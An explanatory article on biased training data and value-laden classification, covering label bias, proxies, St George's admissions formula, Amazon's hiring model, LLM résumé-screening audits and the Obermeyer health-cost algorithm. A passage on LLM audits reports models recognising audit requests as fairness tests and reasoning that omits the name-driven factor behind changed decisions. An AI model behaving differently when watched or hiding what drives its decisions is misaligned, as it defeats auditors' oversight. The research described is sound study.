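# Biased training data and value-laden classification in machine learning

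## How a classifier learns from labelled examples

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, loan applicants into likely payers and likely defaulters, or X-rays into healthy and diseased. Most classifiers today are built with machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program finds the sorting rule instead of a person writing it by hand. People collect past cases with recorded answers, called the training data, and the program searches for a rule that reproduces those answers. The resulting rule is called the model.

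Banks, employers, hospitals, police forces and benefit offices use classifiers to help decide about people, which raises two problems. One is biased training data. If the recorded answers a model learns from contain errors or prejudices, the model tends to reproduce them. The other is value-laden classification. Somebody has to choose the categories, decide what counts as a right answer and set the score that separates one category from the next. Many of these choices are normative judgements, meaning judgements about what is good, fair or acceptable. In practice the two problems overlap, because whether a recorded answer is wrong depends on what somebody meant it to record.

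### Building the model

Building a classifier starts with choosing a target variable, the outcome that the model will predict. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) uses spam filtering as an easy case because people roughly agree on which messages are spam. There is no such agreement on what makes a good employee, so an employer has to choose a measure, such as sales or punctuality. Suppose the employer chooses punctuality, in a city where poorer people, many of them immigrants, live far from the centre and get stuck in traffic. They will be late more often, and the model will rate them lower even if they outperform their colleagues at everything else.

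Barocas and Selbst (2015) made the same point in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, addressed to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law on job discrimination. They wrote that a model estimates whatever somebody has subjectively defined as "good", rather than assessing it objectively. Reasonable people can define the word differently, they argued, and the definitions may differ in how heavily they burden the groups that discrimination law protects, so designers have to compare those effects before they build a model.

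Each training example has a label, the recorded answer that the model treats as correct. The label may come from a person's judgement, an administrative file or an instrument, and even an instrument can be more accurate for one group than another. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) cites the pulse oximeter, which estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood. It missed low oxygen roughly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. A model trained on its readings therefore learns from worse labels for Black patients, even though those labels don't come from human judgement.

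Someone also has to choose the features, the pieces of information about each example that the model may use. An employer cannot record everything about an applicant, so it may use a degree from a famous university, which is easy to look up. Barocas and Selbst pointed out that such a degree may have very little to do with job skills, and that members of some groups graduate from those universities less often. A model that relies on it will overlook capable people in those groups more often.

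Only now does the computer take over. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, write the fitting step as a search for the rule *f* that makes a total error as small as possible, most commonly

L(f) = Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

where xᵢ stands for the features of example *i* and yᵢ for its label, say 1 for "good" and 0 for "not good". The only answers in this formula are the recorded ones. If a label is wrong, the program lowers the total by being wrong in the same way. A person still decides which family of rules to search, from straight-line formulas to large neural networks. Without some such limit, infinitely many rules fit the examples perfectly, and most of them have merely memorised the examples and fail on anything new.

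The finished model usually gives each case a score between 0 and 1, and a person sets the threshold above which a case counts as positive, thereby deciding which mistakes to tolerate. A bank may refuse a loan that its model rates as more likely good than bad, because the score is below the bank's threshold. The developer then tests the model on held-out examples, which were not used in the fitting, and counts how often prediction and label agree. The test is meant to catch models that have only memorised their training data, which do badly on new examples. But the held-out labels come from the same source as the training labels, so the test can miss a bias that they share.

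### Three faults in the data

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, set out to measure how much harm different faults in training data do. Underrepresentation means that the data contain too few examples from a group for a model to be accurate for that group. Label bias means that the labels are wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one group than for another. Proxies are features that correlate with group membership, so a model can in effect recognise the group even if the data don't record it. ("Proxy" can also mean a measurable stand-in for the outcome itself, such as sales figures for merit.) Barocas and Selbst described the case of Evolv, a firm whose tool predicted which employees would soon quit. Evolv found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors, but because American cities are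 racially segregated, that distance can also be a good guide to race. Evolv dropped the distance as a predictor, though other firms kept it.

The experiments used seven public datasets, five made up of tabular records and two of medical images. Ceccon and colleagues damaged the training portion of each in a controlled way, trained ordinary models on it, and tested them on an unaltered portion. The true positive rate is the share of real positives that a model finds (the rest are its false negatives). Their main measure was the gap in this rate, calculated as the rate for the historically advantaged group minus the rate for the disadvantaged one. They split one dataset by gender and again by marital status, which made eight comparisons in total. Proxy strength is how accurately a second model can rank people by group from the other features, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five of the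 comparisons are shown below.

| Data and disadvantaged group | Proxy strength | Gap, no added fault | 80% of group removed | 20% of group's positives relabelled | All of group's positives relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census, high income): women | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Adult: unmarried or divorced people | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| NIH (chest X-rays, disease): women | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
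| Folktables (census survey, employment): non-white people | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Compas (defendants, no reoffence): African Americans | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

Removing four-fifths of the disadvantaged group from the training data changed the gap by no more than 0.03 in any of the eight comparisons. Removing the whole group took the gap for women in the Adult data to 0.21, but elsewhere the gap changed little, and for unmarried people it shrank.

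This goes against a common belief, but Ceccon and colleagues warn developers not to treat it as permission to neglect inclusion. They advise using scarce, well-labelled data about a disadvantaged group for testing first. The result also depends on the datasets. Barocas and Selbst had argued that scarcity should do harm when the traits that predict success in the small group differ from those in the large one. If the few older employees who excel at a job have different credentials from the many younger ones, a model is unlikely to learn what those credentials are worth. In the tabular datasets Ceccon and colleagues used, presumably, much the same features predict a high income or a job in both groups, so the model can learn from the majority what it needs for the minority. Faces may be different. A 2018 test of face-analysis software by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, reported by Zuiderveen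 Borgesius, found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Zuiderveen Borgesius suggests that a shortage of non-white faces in the training pictures may explain some failures of this kind.

Relabelling did far more damage. When the researchers marked a fifth of the high-earning women in the Adult training data as low earners, the gap rose from 0.08 to 0.21, the same as when the training set contained no women. They then asked whether a group with labels that bad would be better off left out of the training data. The gap was smaller without the group in six of the eight comparisons, but most of these differences were smaller than their spread across repeated runs. Only the difference for marital status was clearly larger. The safer reading is that adding people with bad labels to the training data does little to help them.

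How much label bias hurts a group depends on how well other features predict membership in that group. None of these models had the group column as an input, so they could treat the groups differently only through such proxies. In the Adult and X-ray data, where the other features predict group membership almost perfectly, the false labels lowered the disadvantaged group's true positive rate and left the other group's steady. In Folktables, where they predict it much less well, both rates fell together and the gap between them barely grew. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the most predictive proxies one at a time, the effect of label bias on the gap weakened.

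All these figures rely on "unbiased" test sets, which are samples of the original data with no added damage. The original labels may themselves be faulty.

### Random errors and errors that fall on one group

Wrong labels are common, and many do little harm. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) write that models are robust to label noise, meaning generic disagreement between the recorded and the intended label, but sensitive to even modest label bias.

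In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell dense breast tissue from less dense tissue in mammograms. They deliberately mislabelled 30% of the patients in one of the dense categories as not dense, but only within one subgroup of the images. When the subgroup was a random third of the images, so that nothing in an image showed whether it belonged, the true positive rate for that subgroup barely changed, from 0.916 to 0.910. When the subgroup was the images from Fujifilm scanners, which made up 2.7% of the data and which a network can recognise without error, the rate fell from 0.923 to 0.750, because the network had in effect learned a separate, worse rule for those images.

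The threshold can itself cause harm. Stanley and colleagues set it so that the model would wrongly flag 10% of the non-dense images in a separate validation set. When the labelling errors were in scans from Hologic machines, which made up 89% of the data, and the validation labels were correct, the true positive rate for Hologic scans was 0.898. When the validation labels contained the same errors, it was 0.518. The mislabelled dense images now counted as non-dense, so the model's correct high scores for them counted as false positives, and keeping the false positive rate at 10% required a higher threshold for all images. Even errors in the random third lowered the true positive rate under these conditions, but they lowered it equally in all three thirds, to about 0.83.

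### A test that the wrong model passes

An invented case shows why a developer can miss this. An employer has 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, and 500 in each group are qualified. A panel judged all 2,000 correctly, except that it rejected all 150 qualified applicants from a district where only members of group B live. The records therefore contain 500 acceptances from group A and 350 from group B. A developer trains a model on part of these records, with qualifications and home district among the features. The rule that best fits the data is to accept qualified applicants unless they come from that district.

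This rule agrees with the panel on every held-out record, so its accuracy is 100%. But it rejects 30% of group B's qualified applicants and none of group A's. Checking each group separately does not reveal this. The test labels come from the panel, so rejecting the people it misjudged counts as correct, and the true positive rate is 100% for both groups. A model that accepted every qualified applicant would disagree with the panel in 150 of 2,000 cases and score 92.5%, so a developer who chose models by accuracy would discard it.

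The model accepts 50% of group A and 35% of group B, a gap that looks odd and that anyone can calculate without labels. But the same figures would appear if the panel had been right and group B really had fewer qualified applicants. Li and colleagues define label bias as a difference between groups in how often the recorded label matches the one the developer wants, and conclude that nobody can establish it from the data alone. Here the match is 100% in group A and 85% in group B, but calculating the second figure requires knowing who was qualified, which the file does not record. Someone would have to reassess applicants from the district.

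Software that looks for suspicious labels would not find these. Parikh and colleagues, for instance, flag the places where a model confidently predicts something other than the recorded answer, and they caution that the flags may reflect the model's own systematic errors. In the invented case, the model's predictions match every label, so there would be nothing to flag.

Li and colleagues produced a similar illusion with the Adult income data. They assumed that employers want to know something like skill, which women's lower pay conceals, and simulated corrected labels that were positive as often for women as for men. They then trained models on the recorded labels, adding up to 200 examples chosen partly for their expected effect on fairness. With the recorded labels as the standard, the model appeared to serve men worse, and the difference in accuracy between men and women shrank as examples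 were added. The difference grew when they used the corrected labels instead, and women were worse off, though this result depends on the assumption behind those labels. A second experiment showed the same reversal with 1,471 real tweets, comparing careful labels for offensive language with those of the most biased annotator available for each tweet, though it was designed as a worst case.

Deleting the group column does not change the employer's model, because the rule never used that column. Group membership is a cruder signal than district. A model given qualifications and group but not district would learn that the panel accepted 70% of qualified people in group B, score them all at 0.7, and, with a threshold of 0.5, accept every one. The district data allows the model to pick out the 150.

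Deleting the district too would work in this example. The model could then not distinguish the 150 from the other 850 qualified applicants, all of whom the panel accepted, so it would score the whole thousand at 0.85. (The same would happen if the panel's 150 mistakes had fallen at random on qualified people in both groups.) Real files are usually more complicated, because an applicant's school, journey to work and last employer may all reveal the district. Some of these details may also provide accurate information about the applicant, and removing them would make the model worse at assessing applicants.

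### The legal terms

Discrimination law restricts unequal treatment based on protected characteristics, such as race, sex, age or disability. One form of discrimination in US law, disparate treatment, is treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. The other, disparate impact, is using a practice that is neutral on its face but burdens a protected group more, without adequate justification. Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of a rule that employees must be able to lift 100 pounds, which excludes more women than men and is unlawful unless business necessity justifies it.

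A disparate impact case under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, has three stages. The claimant shows the unequal effect, the employer answers that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", and the claimant may reply that a less discriminatory alternative exists. In June 2026 the US Justice Department declared the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), the opinion neither amends Title VII nor ends private and state-law claims.

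European law has near equivalents. Under the European Union's Racial Equality Directive, direct discrimination occurs when someone treats a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts people of a particular racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Zuiderveen Borgesius stresses that indirect discrimination is judged by its effects, so a claimant need not prove intent.

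If groups A and B were ethnic groups, the district rule would fall under disparate impact or indirect discrimination, unless somebody had chosen the district to keep group B out. A claimant would begin with the acceptance rates, 50% versus 35%. The employer would then have to justify the rule, and could point out that the model matched every held-out label.

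## Admissions and hiring models trained on past selections

In 1979 St George's Hospital Medical School in London tested a new screening program by comparing its results with those of the school's selectors. The two agreed so closely that by 1982 the program was making the first round of decisions on every application. In 1988 Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that the program discriminated against women and applicants from ethnic minorities.

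### A formula fitted to the selectors

Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean, wrote the program mainly to save time, though he also hoped to remove inconsistencies in how the staff judged applicants. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, selectors rejected three-quarters of applicants on the written form alone, and about 70% of those they interviewed received an offer, so the first round settled most cases.

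The program was a hand-fitted formula, not machine learning in the modern sense, but it had the same aim as training a classifier, which is to reproduce past decisions. Franglen studied how the selectors chose, wrote rules that produced a score, and changed the rules until the scores matched the selectors' gradings. By 1979 the scores had reached a 90–95% correlation with the panel's gradings, according to Lowry and Macpherson's *A blot on the profession* (1988), an editorial in the BMJ, the British medical journal. The editorial discussed the Commission's report, which had been published nine days earlier, on 25 February 1988, according to the parliamentary answers recorded in Hansard's *st georges medical school* (1988).

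The application form did not ask about race, but the program inferred it from surname and place of birth, classing each applicant as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". IEEE Spectrum, summarising the Commission's findings, reports that applicants could lose 15 points for having a non-European name and that women lost an average of three points for being female.

In *a racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020), Joe Collier, one of the two lecturers who exposed the program, recalls passing the open office of an administrator, William Evans, in November 1986 and asking him to change two entries in a half-finished application on his screen. The applicant scored 19 and would get an interview as a white man, but scored 37 and would not get one as a non-white woman. Lower scores were evidently better, so the program must have added penalty points, whereas IEEE Spectrum reports that it subtracted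 them. The difference of 18 equals the sum of the two penalties, 15 and 3. When Franglen came in and Collier called the program illegal, Franglen replied that it "used to be worse."

Other people at the school had known for years what the program contained. Lowry and Macpherson criticised them for failing to report it, but Collier writes that Evans raised the matter in 1984 and that a manager told Evans to keep it confidential. Internal reviewers also noticed that the rules gave weight to names and birthplaces. According to IEEE Spectrum, Franglen reassured them that these rules came from data on earlier admissions and would make only a marginal difference.

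The Commission concluded that as many as 60 applicants a year, out of about 2,000 (2,500 according to IEEE Spectrum), may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. That is 3% of 2,000 decisions, or 6% if 60 other applicants were interviewed instead. A test that allows the program and the selectors to differ on 5–10% of applicants is too coarse to reveal an error of that size, even with fair selectors. Because these selectors were unfair, removing the program's penalties would probably have lowered its agreement with them and made it look worse.

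Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program had only copied the selectors' existing bias. They noted that St George's had a better record than most London medical schools, with non-European names making up about 12% of its students, compared with 5% at Westminster, and they worried about the other schools. But the program did change selection by applying the selectors' average prejudice to every applicant, including those whose forms might otherwise have reached a fair-minded reader, and by leaving a written rule that investigators could examine. The school accepted the finding and offered places to three people it had previously rejected. The Commission also recommended that the national application form ask about racial origin, since the 12% figure can't be judged high or low without knowing how many members of minorities applied.

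### Amazon's recruiting model

Amazon's engineers later made a similar mistake with machine learning. In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters, citing five people familiar with the project, that a team had been building programs since 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The model learned from résumés sent to the company over ten years, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Amazon scraps AI recruiting tool after it showed bias against women* (2018). By 2015 Amazon had noticed that the model rated candidates for software and other technical jobs differently by gender.

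Amazon's hiring model gave lower ratings to résumés that contained the word "women's" and to graduates of certain women's colleges. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman explains that a model that looks for résumés like those in its training data will reproduce the make-up of the existing workforce. Presumably few Amazon engineers had attended those colleges.

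At St George's, someone could have deleted the two penalties from the formula without changing the rest. Amazon's engineers tried the equivalent by editing the model to treat the women-related terms as neutral. But a résumé contains thousands of words, and any of them may be associated with gender. According to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*, the company gave up by early 2017 because it could not ensure that the model would not discriminate in other ways. According to Arab News' version of the Reuters story (2018), the model was also returning results almost at random.

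### Repairing the training data

Editing a finished model is one option. Another is to change the training data first. Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data Preprocessing Techniques for Classification without Discrimination*, compared several ways to do so. They measured discrimination as the difference between two groups' rates of positive labels:

P(positive | favoured group) − P(positive | other group)

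In the earlier invented example, the employer's panel wrongly rejected 150 qualified people from one district. It accepted 500 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 350 of 1,000 from group B, a difference of 15 percentage points.

The simplest method, suppression, deletes the group column and its closest proxies. This assumes that the panel's prejudice followed the deleted columns and that the remaining patterns in the labels reflect merit. It is also hard to know how many proxies to delete, because, as Barocas notes in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, there is no obvious way to decide how strongly a relevant feature must correlate with a protected one before it becomes worrying.

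Relabelling, which Kamiran and Calders call "massaging", changes some of the recorded labels. A preliminary model ranks everyone. The developer then changes the highest-ranked rejections in the disadvantaged group to acceptances, and the same number of the lowest-ranked acceptances in the favoured group to rejections, until the groups' acceptance rates match. For the invented employer, 75 changes in each group bring both rates to 42.5%. Even if the ranking works perfectly, so that all 75 new acceptances go to people whom the panel misjudged, another 75 misjudged people keep their wrong labels. The 75 people in group A whose labels were changed to rejections were all qualified, so their new labels are wrong. The file therefore still contains 150 wrong labels, now split evenly between the groups.

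Reweighting leaves the labels alone and makes some examples count for more in the fitting. Each combination of group *s* and label *y* gets the weight

w(s, y) = P(s) × P(y) / P(s, y)

which is the share of such examples one would expect if group and label were unrelated, divided by the actual share. An accepted applicant from group B would count as 425/350, or about 1.21 people, and one from group A as 0.85. Rejected applicants would count as 0.88 in group B and 1.15 in group A. Software libraries such as AIF360 offer this as a ready-made step. Resampling achieves much the same by duplicating some records and dropping others.

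Reweighting gives the groups equal acceptance rates in the weighted data, but in this example it would not change a flexible model at all. The panel rejected every qualified applicant from the district, so no weighting can give the model an accepted one to learn from, and the old rule still fits every example perfectly. Reweighting can help only where the records include similar people from the disadvantaged group who were accepted.

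Relabelling and reweighting both assume that the two groups would have had equal rates of positive labels if the panel had judged fairly. They also keep the total number of positives fixed. For the invented employer the first assumption is true and the second is false, since a fair panel would have accepted 1,000 people instead of 850. With real records, a developer usually can't check either. (Whether American law lets an employer adjust labels by race or sex is itself in dispute.)

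*Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (Feldman et al., 2015) describes a test that uses the features and ignores the labels. As in the measure of proxy strength, a second model guesses each person's group from the other features, but this test averages the error rates for the two groups. Blind guessing gives an average error of 0.5. The paper relates this error to the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US agencies use, under which one group's selection rate should not fall below 80% of another's. If a decision breaks the rule, guessing "A" for everyone accepted and "B" for everyone rejected gives an average error of at most 1/2 − β/8, where β is the selection rate of the disadvantaged group. For the invented employer, β is 0.35, so the limit is 0.456, and the actual error is (0.50 + 0.35)/2 = 0.425. Conversely, if no model can guess the group that well from the features, no decision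 based on them with that selection rate can break the rule. In practice, a developer can only say that the models tried so far have failed to do so.

When a dataset fails the test, Feldman and co-authors alter the features. For example, they might give the same exam score to a woman at the 80th percentile among women and a man at the 80th percentile among men. This preserves the order within each group and removes the difference between groups. It assumes that people at the same rank in their own groups are equally qualified, which is reasonable if the exam is biased but wrong if it has measured a real difference in preparation for the job.

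### Language models that screen résumés

A large language model is a program that developers train to predict the next word in vast amounts of text and then adjust with further training, called post-training. An employer can ask it about a résumé without supplying any past hiring decisions, so any bias comes from the general text and the developer's adjustments rather than from one firm's files. Such tools are now in wide use, and Workday, a large vendor of screening software, faces a class action over its own tools.

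Researchers audit these models by submitting the same résumé under different names, a method economists developed to study human employers. This largely avoids the problem of the unseen true label, because identical résumés should get the same answer whether or not the applicant deserves an interview. But the method would not detect bias in a model that ignores names and rejects people by district.

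An early audit found a strong preference for white names. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts have similar lists. They put different first names on 554 résumés, compared these with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and took the closest tenth for each description as the shortlist. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. Male names did better in 51.9% and female names in 11.1%. (The percentages count combinations of model and occupation, so they do not say how many applicants would lose a place.)

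But the racial result depended on the choice of names. The white names in the main experiment were about 5.5 times as common in ordinary text as the Black ones, in line with the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan chose equally common names, Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and white names in only 22.2%. The models may have been responding partly to how familiar a name was. This would still affect real applicants, because their names differ in the same way.

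Models that answer questions directly have changed over time. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked fourteen of them to act as hiring managers and answer yes or no on whether to give a candidate a phone screen. Each judged 24,024 pairs of profiles for real entry-level jobs, and the profiles in each pair differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or white. Thirteen of the models also judged 48,048 pairs that differed in gender. Some of the gaps are below, in percentage points, where a positive figure means the model favoured white or male names.

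| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that significantly favoured white or male names. Its racial gap was somewhat larger than the 1.6 points that a field experiment had found within large American employers. Every later model showed either no significant gap or a gap in the other direction, of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black names and 5.80 in favour of women's. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' post-training first overcorrected and then settled near neutrality. That fits the figures, but they did not test it, and one model is weak evidence for how a whole generation of models behaved.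 Size may also matter, since Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B had almost none.

Which gender a model favours may also depend on the task. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five models, most of them fairly old, estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. Each résumé had twelve versions, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Every model gave the male versions higher salaries on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%, whether its instructions described an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert with fairness training. The DeepSeek model's gap was 2.0% to 2.3%, although Gao and colleagues found a DeepSeek model more likely to call back women than men. The two studies used different model versions and prompts, so their results are not directly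 comparable, but a model could well favour women for interviews and men for pay.

Part of the salary gap came from the wording of the résumés. The male versions contained words such as "decisive", and the female versions words such as "empathetic". Keita and colleagues took 300 of the résumés and swapped the names and the wording separately, using four of the models. The masculine wording raised salaries in every case. With the wording held constant, a male name, title and pronouns raised them in three of the four models under the ordinary recruiter's instructions and in one under the expert's. An audit that changes names and wording together will therefore find a larger "gender" gap than one that changes only a name.

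Adding details about an employer to a prompt can make a model favour candidates by race and gender. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave several leading models real résumés from information technology, along with instructions not to discriminate. With a short prompt, interview rates showed almost no difference by race or gender. When the researchers added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Removing the language about diversity from the text about Meta made little difference, so that language does not seem to be the main cause. Asking the leading commercial models to reason step by step removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top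 10% of candidates. The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for the 63 résumés on which one model changed its decision when the name changed.

Other wording has the opposite effect. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the job advertisement given to six models whose weights anyone can download. Advertisements that stressed assertiveness lowered women's scores, with an effect size of 0.309 on a scale from −1 to 1, and wording that covertly signalled exclusion lowered non-white candidates' scores, with effects of 0.646 to 0.758. However, the prompts stated the candidate's group outright, which few real résumés do, and a further experiment identified that label as the main cause of the lower scores.

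The newest models may also detect when they are being audited. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applicants, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. When the four candidates' profiles differed only in a name that signalled race, or only in a hobby, the models always ranked them equal. When asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of bias or fairness 89% of the time.

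Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also disguised the comparison by mixing profiles of different quality, which cut the rate at which models gave that description unprompted to 2%. They still detected no racial gap. In hiring, they could rule out a penalty for Black names of more than 0.052 places in the ranking, which is less than half the 0.11-place advantage of being listed first. This is good evidence about recent models given short prompts, but it doesn't contradict Karvonen and Marks, who also found almost no bias until they added details about the employer.

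The obvious repair is to hide names from the model, which is a form of suppression. This can change more than the gap between groups. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless ones and found that one model scored a weak application lower when it carried a man's or a woman's name, while another scored a strong application higher when it carried either. Hiding names also leaves other clues to a candidate's group. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a university alumni network to anonymous résumés, and the models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

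Karvonen and Marks got better results by working inside the model. They recorded its internal activity, a long list of numbers **v** at each layer, while it processed examples that signalled one group or the other. The difference between the two averages gives a direction **u** that tracks race or gender. During screening they moved every **v** to the midpoint *b* between the groups along that direction:

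**v**′ = **v** − (⟨**v**, **u**⟩ − *b*) **u**

The term in angle brackets measures how far **v** lies along **u**. In the four downloadable models tested, the change usually brought the gap below one percentage point and always below 2.5. It also reduced the college effect, although the directions had been derived from other material. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. An employer that rents a model over the internet normally has no access to the model's internal vectors, so only the developer could make the change.

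## A health programme that used cost to measure need

Many American hospitals run care management programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating treatment. Because these programmes are expensive, hospitals use software to choose who gets a place. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (*Science*, 2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used commercial model and found that it understated the needs of Black patients. Unlike the models at St George's and Amazon, which had learned from people's past selections, this one learned from insurance bills that accurately recorded what each patient had cost. Race was not among its features. The bias came from the target variable, because the model predicted which patients would be expensive when hospitals wanted to know who needed care.

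### What the model predicted, and why

The industry estimates that hospitals and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year. Outside researchers can rarely see how such a tool works, but Obermeyer and colleagues had this one's inputs, target variable and scores, along with the patients' later bills and medical records. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Most had commercial insurance, and the other 28.8% had Medicare, the federal programme that mainly covers people over 65.

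The model used a year of insurance claims, including each patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. It predicted the patient's total medical spending in the following year. Patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent information to the patient's primary care doctor and asked whether the patient would benefit.

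Cost was a reasonable thing to predict. A hospital would like to choose the patients whom the programme would help most, but it can't observe the same person with and without the extra care. Hospitals therefore assume that the people with the greatest needs will benefit most. Because need has no single measure, they can use cost as a proxy, which every insurer records and which is generally higher for sicker people because they receive more care. Saving money was also one of the programme's aims. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used tools, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. Nonprofit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built similar models.

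### Right about cost, wrong about illness

The model's scores corresponded to almost the same spending for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A developer who compared predicted costs with actual ones would have found very little racial bias.

Less money was spent on Black patients than on white patients who were equally ill. The difference averaged $1,801 a year between patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 between patients with the same particular illnesses. This was true even though Black patients cost more per person overall ($8,442 against $7,540). They were also considerably sicker, with an average of 1.90 active chronic illnesses against 1.20.

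A simplified calculation shows how a correct forecast of cost becomes a biased measure of need. Suppose each illness adds *b* dollars to a patient's yearly cost, and a Black patient receives *d* dollars less care than a white patient with the same illnesses. If *h* is the number of illnesses, the two patients have the same cost, and so the same score, when

b × h(Black) − d = b × h(white)

which means that h(Black) = h(white) + d/b. The Black patient has to have d/b more illnesses to get the same score. Making the model more accurate doesn't help, since a perfect forecast of cost would contain the whole difference. Adding race to the features would change little either, because the forecasts were already about right for both groups.

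In the hospital's data, Black patients at the 97th percentile of the score had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, a gap of 26.3%. Counts of illnesses depend partly on what doctors record, so the researchers also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure. At the same score, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Earlier research suggests that a blood pressure difference of this size is associated with 7.6% higher mortality, and an HbA1c difference of this size with 30% higher mortality.

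The records do not show why Black patients received less care. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty plays a part even among insured people, who may lack transport or be unable to leave work or children. Race may also matter directly, through discrimination, mistrust or poor communication. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Those who saw a Black doctor accepted significantly more of the recommended preventive care.

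To estimate how the gap in health affected selection, the researchers simulated a programme without it. They replaced white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, this raised the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure is the study's best known, but no hospital could have reached it just by switching models, because the simulation used illnesses from the year that the model was supposed to predict.

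Doctors had the final say over most enrolments and might have corrected the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random within each band of scores, at the same enrolment rates, would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance (the paper reports p = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the most predicted illnesses within each band would have given 26.9%.

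### Training on a different target

The researchers then trained three models of their own on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. All three left out race and differed only in the target variable. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (spending on emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table shows the share of all costs and conditions that belonged to the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

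| Target variable | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target, and none did badly on the others. But the Black share of the top group nearly doubled between the first model and the last. Someone who compared the models only on predictive performance would see modest differences and might choose cost because it is the easiest target to obtain.

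The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the company on a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The new target cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758, with the same features and training method.

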